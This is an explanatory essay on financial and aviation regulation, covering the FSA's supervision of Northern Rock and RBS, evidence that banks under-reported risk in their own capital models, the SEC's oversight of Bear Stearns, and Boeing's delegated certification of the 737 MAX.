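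ARROW made that kind of error hard to correct. Supervisors who trusted a bank's controls gave it a lower score, and a lower score meant fewer of the checks that could have shown their trust was misplaced. The FSA did not put any of the largest British banks in the "high" band for probability until May 2008.

After a review, the FSA wrote to the firm's board about the risks it had found and usually attached a risk mitigation programme, which listed what the firm had to fix. Between reviews, supervisors of the most important firms held scheduled meetings with senior managers, a practice known as "close and continuous" supervision. A separate department monitored the firms' returns and alerted supervisors only if a firm broke a limit or showed another warning sign.

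### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had grown quickly on money borrowed from financial markets, while its rivals relied more on savers' deposits. Market lenders can withdraw their money much faster than most savers do. They stopped lending in August 2007, and on 14 September savers began queuing to take their money out. It was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*. The committee's MPs blamed the directors first, for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

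The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. In February 2006 an FSA panel had lengthened the gap between the bank's full reviews from two years to three, The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reported. Hector Sants, who became chief executive of the FSA shortly before the run, told MPs that a three-year gap was inadequate and that only three of the FSA's 2,000 or more staff worked permanently on the bank, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

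The panel also set no risk mitigation programme for Northern Rock. Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that it was the only high-impact firm without one. Close and continuous meetings therefore mattered more than usual, but supervisors held only eight in the whole period, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day and two were telephone calls.

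The auditors' average of 43 meetings at the five largest retail banks covers only the part of 2007 before 9 August, so it should be compared with Northern Rock's seven. A newspaper column reposted in the Equitable Members Action Group's *FSA Press Coverage March 2008* (2008) gave a different average, 74 over two years, but Northern Rock had far fewer meetings on either count.

The supervisors also lacked the right background. Until February 2007, Northern Rock was supervised by teams that dealt mainly with insurers. Three successive heads of department were responsible for the bank, and none met its senior managers. The auditors could find no formal records of key meetings. The supervisors had also given the review panel no serious financial analysis, although the FSA's procedures did not require any. A simple comparison with other banks would have shown how unusual Northern Rock's borrowing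 was. In 2001, a review of the failed insurer Equitable Life had recommended that the FSA staff its teams with people who had the necessary expertise.

When the Financial Services Authority published a summary of the audit in March 2008, its board reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation". The head of internal audit agreed that the framework was sound and said the problem was mainly how staff had applied it. The board added that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. Sants said this was impossible to judge.

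The board had a point, but it reflected badly on the FSA. By August 2007 a supervisor could do little, since a bank can't replace its lenders in the middle of a panic. In 2005 or 2006 the FSA could have pressed Northern Rock to borrow for longer periods or hold more cash. But it had decided to give low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when its lenders want their money back. Another 36 meetings under that policy might have produced better records without making the bank safer.

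### Royal Bank of Scotland

The FSA held 511 meetings with the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) from 2005 until the bank failed on 7 October 2008, including 119 that were part of the close and continuous schedule. RBS still needed £45.5 billion of new capital from the government.

At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people in more than 50 countries. The FSA team supervising it had seven members in early 2005 and the equivalent of five by September 2007, after managers merged it with the Barclays team under a policy of "fewer, better staff". One person covered investment banking at both banks. When that person left in September 2007, the FSA found no replacement until the end of April 2008. By June 2011 the team for RBS alone had 23 members.

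The team also had a lot of other work. The FSA wanted every firm to prove that it was treating customers fairly, and supervisors spent much of their time reading the evidence. Specialists were busy checking the models that large banks would soon use to calculate their own capital requirements. Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks.

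Even so, the supervisors noticed one of the main dangers early. In 2005 they identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk, and they considered capping the bank's commercial lending. They decided, in line with FSA philosophy, that growth was a matter for the bank's board. Instead they asked RBS to test how it would cope with a severe recession, but they did not press hard enough when progress was slow.

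The FSA's supervisors had also sent Fred Goodwin, RBS's chief executive, a draft of their 2005 letter before it went to his board. He proposed changes, and the FSA's reviewers thought the supervisors should have refused two of them, including one that may have softened the warning about corporate lending.

Relations improved after that, and the FSA gave RBS regulatory dividends in 2006 and 2007. The list of issues for the bank to address shrank from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. RBS lost £32.5 billion on its loans between 2007 and 2010, particularly on commercial property. That was nearly twice what it lost on the complicated credit trading usually associated with the crisis.

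In April 2007 RBS told the FSA that it and two partners intended to bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, in what became the largest bank takeover up to that time. The information RBS received from ABN AMRO amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need the FSA's approval, and the FSA had no procedure for assessing such a deal. The supervisors' next letter to the RBS board, sent in October just after the purchase, expressly left out the risks of the takeover, which they planned to assess in the second half of 2008.

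When the FSA examined its supervision of Northern Rock in 2008, it defended its approach and blamed staff for applying it badly. In its 2011 report on RBS, it found that supervisors had mostly done what their managers expected, and it blamed the approach instead.

### Why nobody at RBS was punished

The FSA's enforcement lawyers looked for a case against RBS's senior managers and decided they would probably lose. A bad commercial decision is not a breach if a reasonable person could have made it with the information available at the time. RBS's research on ABN AMRO was inadequate for the risks, but it was typical of hostile takeovers, and there was no code or standard for how much research a bank should do. The head of RBS's investment bank, Johnny Cameron, agreed not to take another full-time job in the industry. He admitted nothing, and the FSA made no finding against him.

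The lawyers also had to consider what the FSA had known at the time and how it had responded. A regulator that hears about a risk and raises no objection will struggle to argue years later that taking the risk was unreasonable. Weak supervision can therefore rule out a later penalty under a principle. The regulator's silence matters less under a fixed limit, because the limit is already written down.

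Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, suggested putting the burden of proof on the directors of a failed bank. They could face an automatic ban from senior jobs in finance unless they could show that they had argued against the decisions that caused the failure.

### Did the principles fail?

Sants abandoned the label in a March 2009 speech, saying that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles", according to Investment Executive. He said the FSA would now be "outcomes-focused" and that people should be "very frightened" of it. *The Turner Review* (2009), published the same month, put more weight on excessive faith in markets and on weak capital and liquidity rules.

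Sants's remark does not describe RBS well. The FSA investigated the bank's managers at length and did not establish dishonesty. It described overconfidence, which most of the industry and many regulators shared.

The capital rules are the best evidence against blaming principles-based regulation for RBS's failure. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer, and a detailed, internationally agreed rule set the minimum as a number. The FSA's reviewers found no evidence that RBS ever fell below it. They estimated that under the stricter definitions adopted after the crisis, the bank's core capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The new minimum is 4.5%, and the largest banks need about 9.5% to pay dividends without restriction.

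A numerical rule also covered liquidity. It required large British banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover several days of sterling withdrawals. RBS borrowed heavily in other currencies, which the rule did not count. The FSA acknowledged weaknesses in the rule in 2003 but in 2004 dropped its plans to reform it. Its handbook advised supervisors to consider monitoring banks' foreign-currency business, but for most of the period they did not monitor RBS's.

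The principle that banks must maintain "adequate" financial resources could have filled both gaps. A supervisor could have used it to tell RBS that the legal minimum was not adequate for a bank funding such fast growth with overnight loans. The supervisor would have needed to know the balance sheet in detail and be willing to argue with Goodwin. Five people with a duty to consider London's competitiveness were poorly placed to do either.

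Black noted that the crisis had damaged the reputation of several fashionable techniques, including reliance on firms' internal controls and regulation by risk score, and that detailed rules had done little better. In her account, the FSA had staked so much of its reputation on principles that it had to withdraw them and introduce a new approach under another name. Other regulators, including Japan's, were adopting the idea as the FSA dropped it. She had long distinguished principles in the rulebook from the way a regulator behaves, and the failures in this case are easier to connect with the FSA's behaviour than with its principles.

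Cristie Ford, a Canadian legal scholar, defended principles more directly in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). She argued that they can turn into self-regulation unless the regulator meets three conditions, all of which the FSA fell short on. The regulator needs enough staff, information and expertise to counterbalance the industry. It also has to understand how complexity affects markets, and hear from people outside the circle of firms and officials who share the same assumptions.

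The principles-based programme still bears some of the blame. It included the regulatory dividend and the habit of leaving strategy to firms' boards. Its showpiece, the drive to treat customers fairly, took up supervisors' time while the banks became more fragile. The written principles did not require any of this, but they made it easy to present thin supervision as modern.

American regulators had more rules and far more examiners, and they did no better. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $307 billion of assets, failed in September 2008. A Senate subcommittee later found that its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years without forcing the bank to correct its lending. The agency was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid more than a tenth of them. Canada's bank regulator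 called itself principles-based, and no Canadian bank failed or took government capital. But the regulator also had a fixed rule limiting banks' assets to roughly 20 times their capital.

Principles could also be powerful when the FSA chose to use them. British banks had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments during illness or unemployment but which many buyers could never have claimed on. In 2010 the FSA told firms to judge old complaints against the principles as well as the detailed sales rules. The banks' trade association, the BBA, had asked the FSA after Northern Rock to keep its "proportionate regulatory framework". It now argued in court that a firm that had followed the detailed rules could not owe compensation under a principle. The High Court ruled against it in April 2011, and firms eventually paid out more than £38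 billion, a total that reflects both the reach of the principles and how long the regulator had let the sales continue.

### What replaced the FSA

Parliament split the FSA in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers and markets. Prudential supervisors can therefore no longer be drawn into conduct work during quiet periods for banks.

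The new bodies kept the principles but changed how firms were supervised. The FCA inherited all eleven principles, and the PRA wrote eight Fundamental Rules of its own, one of which requires a firm to "act in a prudent manner". The FSA had already started to change supervision. Between October 2008 and June 2011 it increased its number of risk specialists from 87 to 253, and it assigned more than 50 supervisors and specialists to a single nine-month review of RBS.

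The PRA calls its method judgement-based. Supervisors form their own view of whether a bank's business plan is sound, and they can demand changes before the bank has broken any rule. They also place each firm on a five-stage scale by how close it is to failing. At each stage, they consider a set of actions, such as restricting dividends or preparing to close the bank. A supervisor who does nothing has to explain why, which ARROW did not require.

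No British bank of RBS's size has failed since. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank came closest to causing a wider problem, in March 2023, and the Bank of England sold it to HSBC over a weekend. Banks now also hold much more capital, so the absence of large failures isn't due to supervision alone.

The next reform made senior managers personally accountable. Since March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators have since extended the system to insurers and most other financial firms. If a firm breaches a requirement, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder for executives to claim that someone else was responsible for a decision.

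Parliament had originally required the manager to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, much as British safety law does with employers. The government dropped that requirement before anyone used it, so the regulator has to prove the case. Penalties have been rare. Regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. Most firms the PRA surveyed in 2020 said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms seldom give their supervisor a negative answer to such a question.

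The FCA returned to principles in July 2023 with the Consumer Duty. Under a new twelfth principle, a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Detailed requirements explain what this means for how firms design, price and describe products and help customers afterwards. Firms must also collect and act on evidence of how their customers fare, which the old duty of fairness did not spell out.

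One early test was insurance that pays the difference between a written-off car's value and what the owner originally paid or still owes. The FCA found that only 6% of premiums went back to customers in claims, while some sellers took up to 70% in commission. In February 2024, insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling it until they could show it was fair value. The FCA could easily check the share of premiums paid out in claims, but it is harder to measure whether customers understood a pension or received good advice.

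Pressure to lighten regulation has also returned. Parliament removed the duty to consider competitiveness when it broke up the FSA, but in 2023 it gave both successors a secondary objective to support competitiveness and growth. In November 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said some post-crisis rules had gone too far. In February 2025 the FCA stopped expecting boards to appoint a Consumer Duty champion, and later that year it began work on narrowing the duty's reach among wholesale firms. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed changes meant to halve the accountability regime's burden on firms. That October, regulators cut the most senior bankers' wait for their full bonuses from eight years to four. Turner had wanted a longer wait, so that bankers would still have money at stake when their decisions went wrong.

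## Banks allowed to measure their own risk, 1996 to 2026

The capital minimum that RBS never broke was a numerical rule, but large banks were increasingly doing part of the calculation themselves. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks estimate much of that risk with their own models.

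The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that writes international banking standards, published the first international agreement on bank capital in 1988. It sorted assets into a few broad classes and gave each a fixed risk weight, so banks had nothing to estimate. Almost every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so the bank needed capital worth 8% of the loan. A €100 million loan needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was strong or struggling. The struggling company would pay more interest, so a bank that wanted to earn more from the same capital had a reason to lend to it instead.

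The Committee first accepted banks' own models in 1996, for trading. Banks had complained that its standard formulas, unlike their own models, did not account for how a gain on one position can offset a loss on another. Their usual measure was value at risk, or VaR. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The capital requirement was at least three times the ten-day VaR.

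Basel II, which the Committee agreed in 2004, let banks use their own risk estimates for loans as well. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the Committee's formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors have to approve the models before the bank can use them for this purpose.

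### What a lower estimate is worth

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company. The Committee's own tables, reproduced in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), give the loan a weight of 92.32% if the probability of default is 1%, and 69.61% if it is 0.5%. They assume that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default, that the loan has a maturity of two and a half years and that the company has yearly sales of €50 million. The capital required at each probability is

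€100 million × 0.9232 × 0.08 = €7.39 million

€100 million × 0.6961 × 0.08 = €5.57 million

Halving the estimate saves the bank about €1.8 million of capital on one loan, which it can use to support more lending.

A supervisor would struggle to show that the lower estimate was wrong. A bank with 500 similar borrowers should expect five defaults a year if the probability of default is 1%, and two or three if it is 0.5%. But even at 1%, it would see three or fewer defaults in about a quarter of years if defaults were independent. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even weaker evidence for the lower estimate.

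### German loans before and after approval

Germany's gradual adoption of Basel II gave researchers a way to test the estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the models, because the systems were expensive to build. These banks moved one portfolio at a time, since supervisors had to approve each model and wanted evidence that the bank had used it for at least three years. During the changeover, the same bank's default estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

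Estimates that affected capital requirements were too low in every year, while those that did not were about right or slightly too high. For loans to the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower if they counted towards capital. The gap between predicted and actual default rates was widest in the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where banks predicted that about 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year and 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

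Banks charged average interest of 8.8% on the loans with low risk estimates and 7.9% on the others, which suggests the banks knew which loans were riskier. The researchers had to infer these rates from repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is too optimistic may offer the best terms and win the business. That bank then accumulates borrowers it has misjudged, without anyone misreporting anything. The timing fits this account, because estimates on existing loans did not fall when a portfolio changed over, and new loans had the larger errors. But a bank that sincerely thought a borrower was safe would probably charge it less, so the interest rates count against this being the whole explanation. The timing also fits a bank that deliberately underestimated risk only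 on new loans, since supervisors would have noticed a sudden drop in the estimates on existing ones.

Behn and colleagues found that banks' risk estimates became less accurate when capital requirements depended on them, and were least accurate where the bank had most to gain. Banks with less capital, for example, reported lower default probabilities for the same company. The researchers did not claim to have found fraud, and their data can't show what any particular loan officer or manager intended.

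The supervisors had scrutinized the models, and those they approved were better than unapproved ones at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. But the estimates were too low overall, which was hard for supervisors to detect. Some banks had more than 100 models, and supervisors examined them one at a time. Each model had too few defaults to reveal the pattern that became clear when the researchers combined them. Supervisors also did not receive the interest rates.

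### Different banks, the same borrower

When several banks share a loan, a regulator can compare their estimates of its risk without waiting for a default. Regulators can't make this comparison where each firm tests only its own product, as AI developers do. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses American data on 14,870 shared loans from 2010 to 2013, for which 15 very large banks reported estimates.

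Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. The probability of default they reported could be as much as one percentage point lower than that reported by banks with plenty of capital, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The tendency was stronger for borrowers whose shares were not publicly traded, because outsiders have less information about them with which to contradict the bank.

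Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and still found lower risk estimates when capital was weak. The pattern therefore can't be explained by a lasting difference in temperament, such as some banks being bolder than their competitors and believing their own low estimates. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests the banks left out information they had used to set those rates. These findings make a motive to save capital more likely but don't prove one. Some of the banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, so low estimates could save them capital only later.

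The two studies also drew opposite predictions from the same formula. Behn and colleagues expected the most under-reporting on safe loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expected more on risky loans, where a bank has to cut the estimate further to get the same saving. Each study found the pattern it predicted, and both patterns can be real, since errors can be proportionally larger on safe loans but larger in percentage points on risky ones. Still, because the same theory of incentives can explain either pattern, each result is weaker evidence that banks under-reported on purpose than it seems on its own.

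Disagreement between banks' risk estimates is not by itself evidence of bias. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave widely different estimates for the same loans, but that only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, linked such differences to model design and private information as well as incentives.

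### Trading losses larger than predicted

Trading models are easier to check, because a bank learns every day whether it lost more than its VaR. In a test called back-testing, regulators count the days in the past year when it did, known as "exceptions". Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red. The multiplier in the capital requirement rises with the count, from three to a maximum of four.

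That penalty is small compared with the possible saving. Suppose an honest bank's VaR is $100 million, so it needs $300 million of capital. A bank with the same risk that reports $50 million needs only $150 million. If it has ten exceptions, the higher multiplier raises its requirement to $200 million, still $100 million less than the honest bank's. The back-test therefore deters underreporting only if the supervisor also makes the bank fix its model or withdraws approval.

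*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. If a bank estimates its risk accurately at 99% confidence, its losses should exceed the estimate on 1% of trading days, or an average of 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 of these exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, so in calm years they were reporting too much risk, if anything. From 2007 to 2009 they averaged 1.52.

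Markets became far more volatile in those years, which would have caused more exceptions even at banks that measured their risk honestly. But exceptions were more common at banks that had just lost capital. A one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the overall average. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting a low VaR, and any penalty comes months later, when raising money may be easier.

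Banks with poor models might lose money and have exceptions for the same reason. To address this objection, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just inside yellow has less to lose from further exceptions than one just inside green, but its model is unlikely to be much worse. The banks just inside yellow had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter. This is good evidence that incentives affected reported risk, though it doesn't show whether banks acted deliberately or were reluctant to update a convenient model. Sizova, an economist who studied banks' changes of model, found that they were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that implied a higher capital requirement than to one that implied a lower requirement, which doesn't fit the idea that banks always pick the model with the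 lowest requirement.

### The SEC and the five investment banks

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had little experience of supervising whole banking groups, let American investment banks use their own models to calculate their brokerages' capital if the entire group accepted SEC supervision. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. The models offered easier capital treatment, and the European Union was threatening to restrict foreign groups that had no supervisor at home.

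The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that the programme had about 25 staff for the five firms. A team of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and financial reports. The inspection office had seven people and no head, and it completed no inspections in the 18 months before the audit. The SEC had admitted four of the five firms before finishing the inspections of their applications. Its rule required outside auditors to review each firm's risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this.

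The SEC's small staff knew before Bear Stearns joined the program that the firm's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff and mortgage expertise, and that its reviews of mortgage models were late. In 2006 they discussed problems at a subsidiary. The finance professor who advised the audit thought those problems involved precisely the risks that became the subprime crisis. But the SEC did not make Bear Stearns reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

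One reason was the capital rule, which required Bear Stearns to keep its capital above 10% of risk-weighted assets. The firm did so until the end. The professor concluded that SEC staff acted as though they had no mandate to ask for more while the firm was above that minimum. Under Basel II, however, supervisors were supposed to demand extra capital where a firm's particular risks called for it. The FSA had the same power over RBS and made the same mistake.

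The SEC's test of whether a firm could survive a panic was less realistic than Bear Stearns's own. The SEC assumed that a firm might be unable to borrow without collateral for a year, but that lenders would always accept good collateral. From November 2006, Bear Stearns was arranging committed loans in case lenders refused good collateral, and it also ran a 60-day test that did not assume they would accept it. In early March 2008, Bear Stearns held as much as $21 billion in cash and easily sold assets, when the SEC required only $5 billion. In the week of 10 March, lenders refused to lend to it even against good collateral, and that weekend JPMorgan agreed to buy it with help from the Federal Reserve.

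The SEC Office of Inspector General said it had not tried to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed a sudden loss of confidence and noted that other regulators had not foreseen the loss of secured lending either. He ended the programme in September 2008, after Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and the three remaining firms had agreed to a takeover or applied to become bank holding companies. He said in a statement that "voluntary regulation does not work" because a firm could leave whenever it liked.

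That explains only part of the failure. A firm that left would have lost its capital treatment and had trouble in Europe, and the audit describes many warnings that SEC staff never turned into demands. The SEC also failed to set any limit on borrowing when it took on supervision of whole groups. Critics have instead blamed it for dropping a debt limit of 15 times capital in 2004 and allowing Bear Stearns to reach 33. But the old limit applied to brokerage subsidiaries, which could choose a different test, while the figure of 33 compares the whole group's assets with its capital. Congress's audit office later found that some of these groups had been more indebted in 1998.

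### The London Whale

At JPMorgan in 2012, a new model made a growing risk look smaller. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed deposits that the bank had not lent out, and its London traders had built up very large bets on companies' creditworthiness. Other traders nicknamed one of them the London Whale. In January the bets pushed JPMorgan over its own VaR limit. At the end of that month the office adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported risk from $132 million to $66 million, and the traders then added to their positions.

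The bank's own investigation found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as its designer had intended, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. This seems to have been an honest mistake, but it went uncorrected because the lower risk figure was welcome. If it had doubled the reported risk instead, someone would probably have found it within days.

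According to a later Senate investigation, JPMorgan mentioned both the broken limit and the new model that would lower the unit's VaR in routine reports to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but the regulator did not follow up. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades lost about $6.2 billion. JPMorgan could absorb the loss, but the episode showed that even a bank with some of the industry's best risk managers could misuse a model.

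### Limits on the models

Regulators kept the models after the crisis but put limits on them, and they still use back-testing for trading. The market turmoil over American tariffs in the spring of 2025 produced the most back-testing exceptions at large American banks since 2021, and JPMorgan then had to hold billions of dollars more in capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

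Supervisors have examined the models for loans more closely. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, and its decisions increased their risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. A supervisor with enough specialists can therefore correct the estimates, though at considerable expense. In 2017 the Basel Committee raised the lowest default probability a bank may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05% and stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to the largest companies.

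Banks must now also have capital of at least 3% of their total exposures, regardless of how risky those exposures are or what the banks' models estimate. On its own this limit is loose, since it allows exposures of about 33 times capital, close to the cruder figure for Bear Stearns. The United States set a higher minimum for its largest banks but relaxed it in 2026.

The most important change is the output floor, which the Committee also agreed in 2017. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the standard weights, and the total it uses may not fall below 72.5% of the standard figure. If the models give €50 billion and the standard weights give €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, which raises its minimum capital at 8% from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

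Banks object that standard weights mismeasure risk, and the arithmetic supports their objection. The table shows how much a €100 million loan adds to a bank's required capital when the standard weight is 100%, using the Committee's illustrative weights for the model.

| Probability of default | Standard method | Bank's model | Bank held at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | €8.0 million | €1.6 million | €5.8 million |
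| 0.5% | €8.0 million | €5.6 million | €5.8 million |
| 1% | €8.0 million | €7.4 million | €5.8 million |

A bank held at the floor needs the same capital for each of these borrowers, so it has a reason to prefer the riskiest, as it did under the 1988 rules. But it gains nothing by halving a risk estimate. A regulator cannot reward accurate estimates of low risk without also rewarding inaccurate ones, unless it can tell them apart. Behn and colleagues thought their results favoured simpler rules with less discretion, but they did not try to weigh the benefits of better-priced lending against the lost capital.

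Governments have adopted the floor slowly. The EU began phasing it in on 1 January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to introduce the floor at 60% on 1 January 2027 and raise it to 72.5% in 2030. The EU has also twice postponed the new rules on trading risk.

The United States already had a stricter safeguard, under a law passed in 2010. Its largest banks calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the standard weights, and must meet whichever is higher. In 2023 regulators proposed to stop letting banks use their own models for loans, and the banks campaigned against the higher capital requirements in the same plan. The regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026, as lawyers from Simpson Thacher wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

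The EU has also made a temporary concession for companies without a credit rating, which most European companies lack. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for such a company if the bank estimates its probability of default at no more than 0.5%. With the floor at 72.5%, this would reduce the capital for a €100 million loan from €5.8 million to €3.8 million.

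## Boeing and the certification work delegated to it, 2005 to 2026

In American aviation, many of the people who approve a manufacturer's work are its own employees, whereas government supervisors approved the risk estimates that banks made for themselves. Boeing staff carry out most of the checks on Boeing's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they did so for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

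### One failure in a billion hours

Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA must certify that the design meets its standards. Many of these are detailed rules, such as the requirement that one type of emergency exit be at least 24 inches wide and 48 inches high. For an aircraft's systems, however, the FAA mainly sets an outcome. A failure that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

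Regulators derived that figure from the accident record of earlier jets. Those aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that a large aircraft might have 100 different faults capable of destroying it. The share allowed to each fault is

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

Nobody can test a new design against this standard, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The manufacturer instead estimates the probability from the failure rates of parts and from assumptions about how pilots will respond. Before the aircraft enters service, the FAA therefore has no measured outcome to check and can only judge the manufacturer's argument that the design meets the standard, as HSE does with an offshore safety case.

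How much argument the manufacturer has to supply depends on how bad it thinks the failure would be.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a clear loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million |
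| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the manufacturer has to trace the faults that could cause it, alone or in combination, and calculate their probability. A major failure usually requires much less analysis. The FAA added the major and hazardous classes to the regulation itself only in 2024, along with an explicit ban on designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

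How a manufacturer classifies a failure, and therefore how it designs the system, depends on what it assumes about pilots. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours and the fleet flies 3 million hours a year. The fleet will have 30 such failures a year. If every crew recovers, the manufacturer can call the failure major, and one sensor is enough. If one crew in 100 does not recover, the fleet will lose an aircraft about every three years. The standard for a catastrophic failure would allow one loss in more than 300 years. To meet that standard with a single sensor, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover. A second, independent sensor would reduce the chance of two wrong readings in the same hour to one in 10 billion.

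### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

For more than 50 years, the FAA has used people in the industry to do some of its checking. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives" while it was developing the MAX. Boeing paid them, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers and advisers.

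*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the reasons for the change. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA had too few staff to examine everything, and its specialists were spending time answering a stream of queries from the representatives who did certification work on its behalf. The manufacturers' engineers also knew the products better. The FAA meant to leave familiar, low-risk work to the companies and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

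The safety record made this look reasonable. In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. But most aircraft flying in that period were built to designs the FAA had certified before the 2005 system took effect, so the record was weak evidence of how well the new system worked.

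A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer said that check "is no longer there."

### How MCAS reached passengers

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position made the nose tend to rise too easily in certain manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing wrote software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor on the side of the aircraft showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

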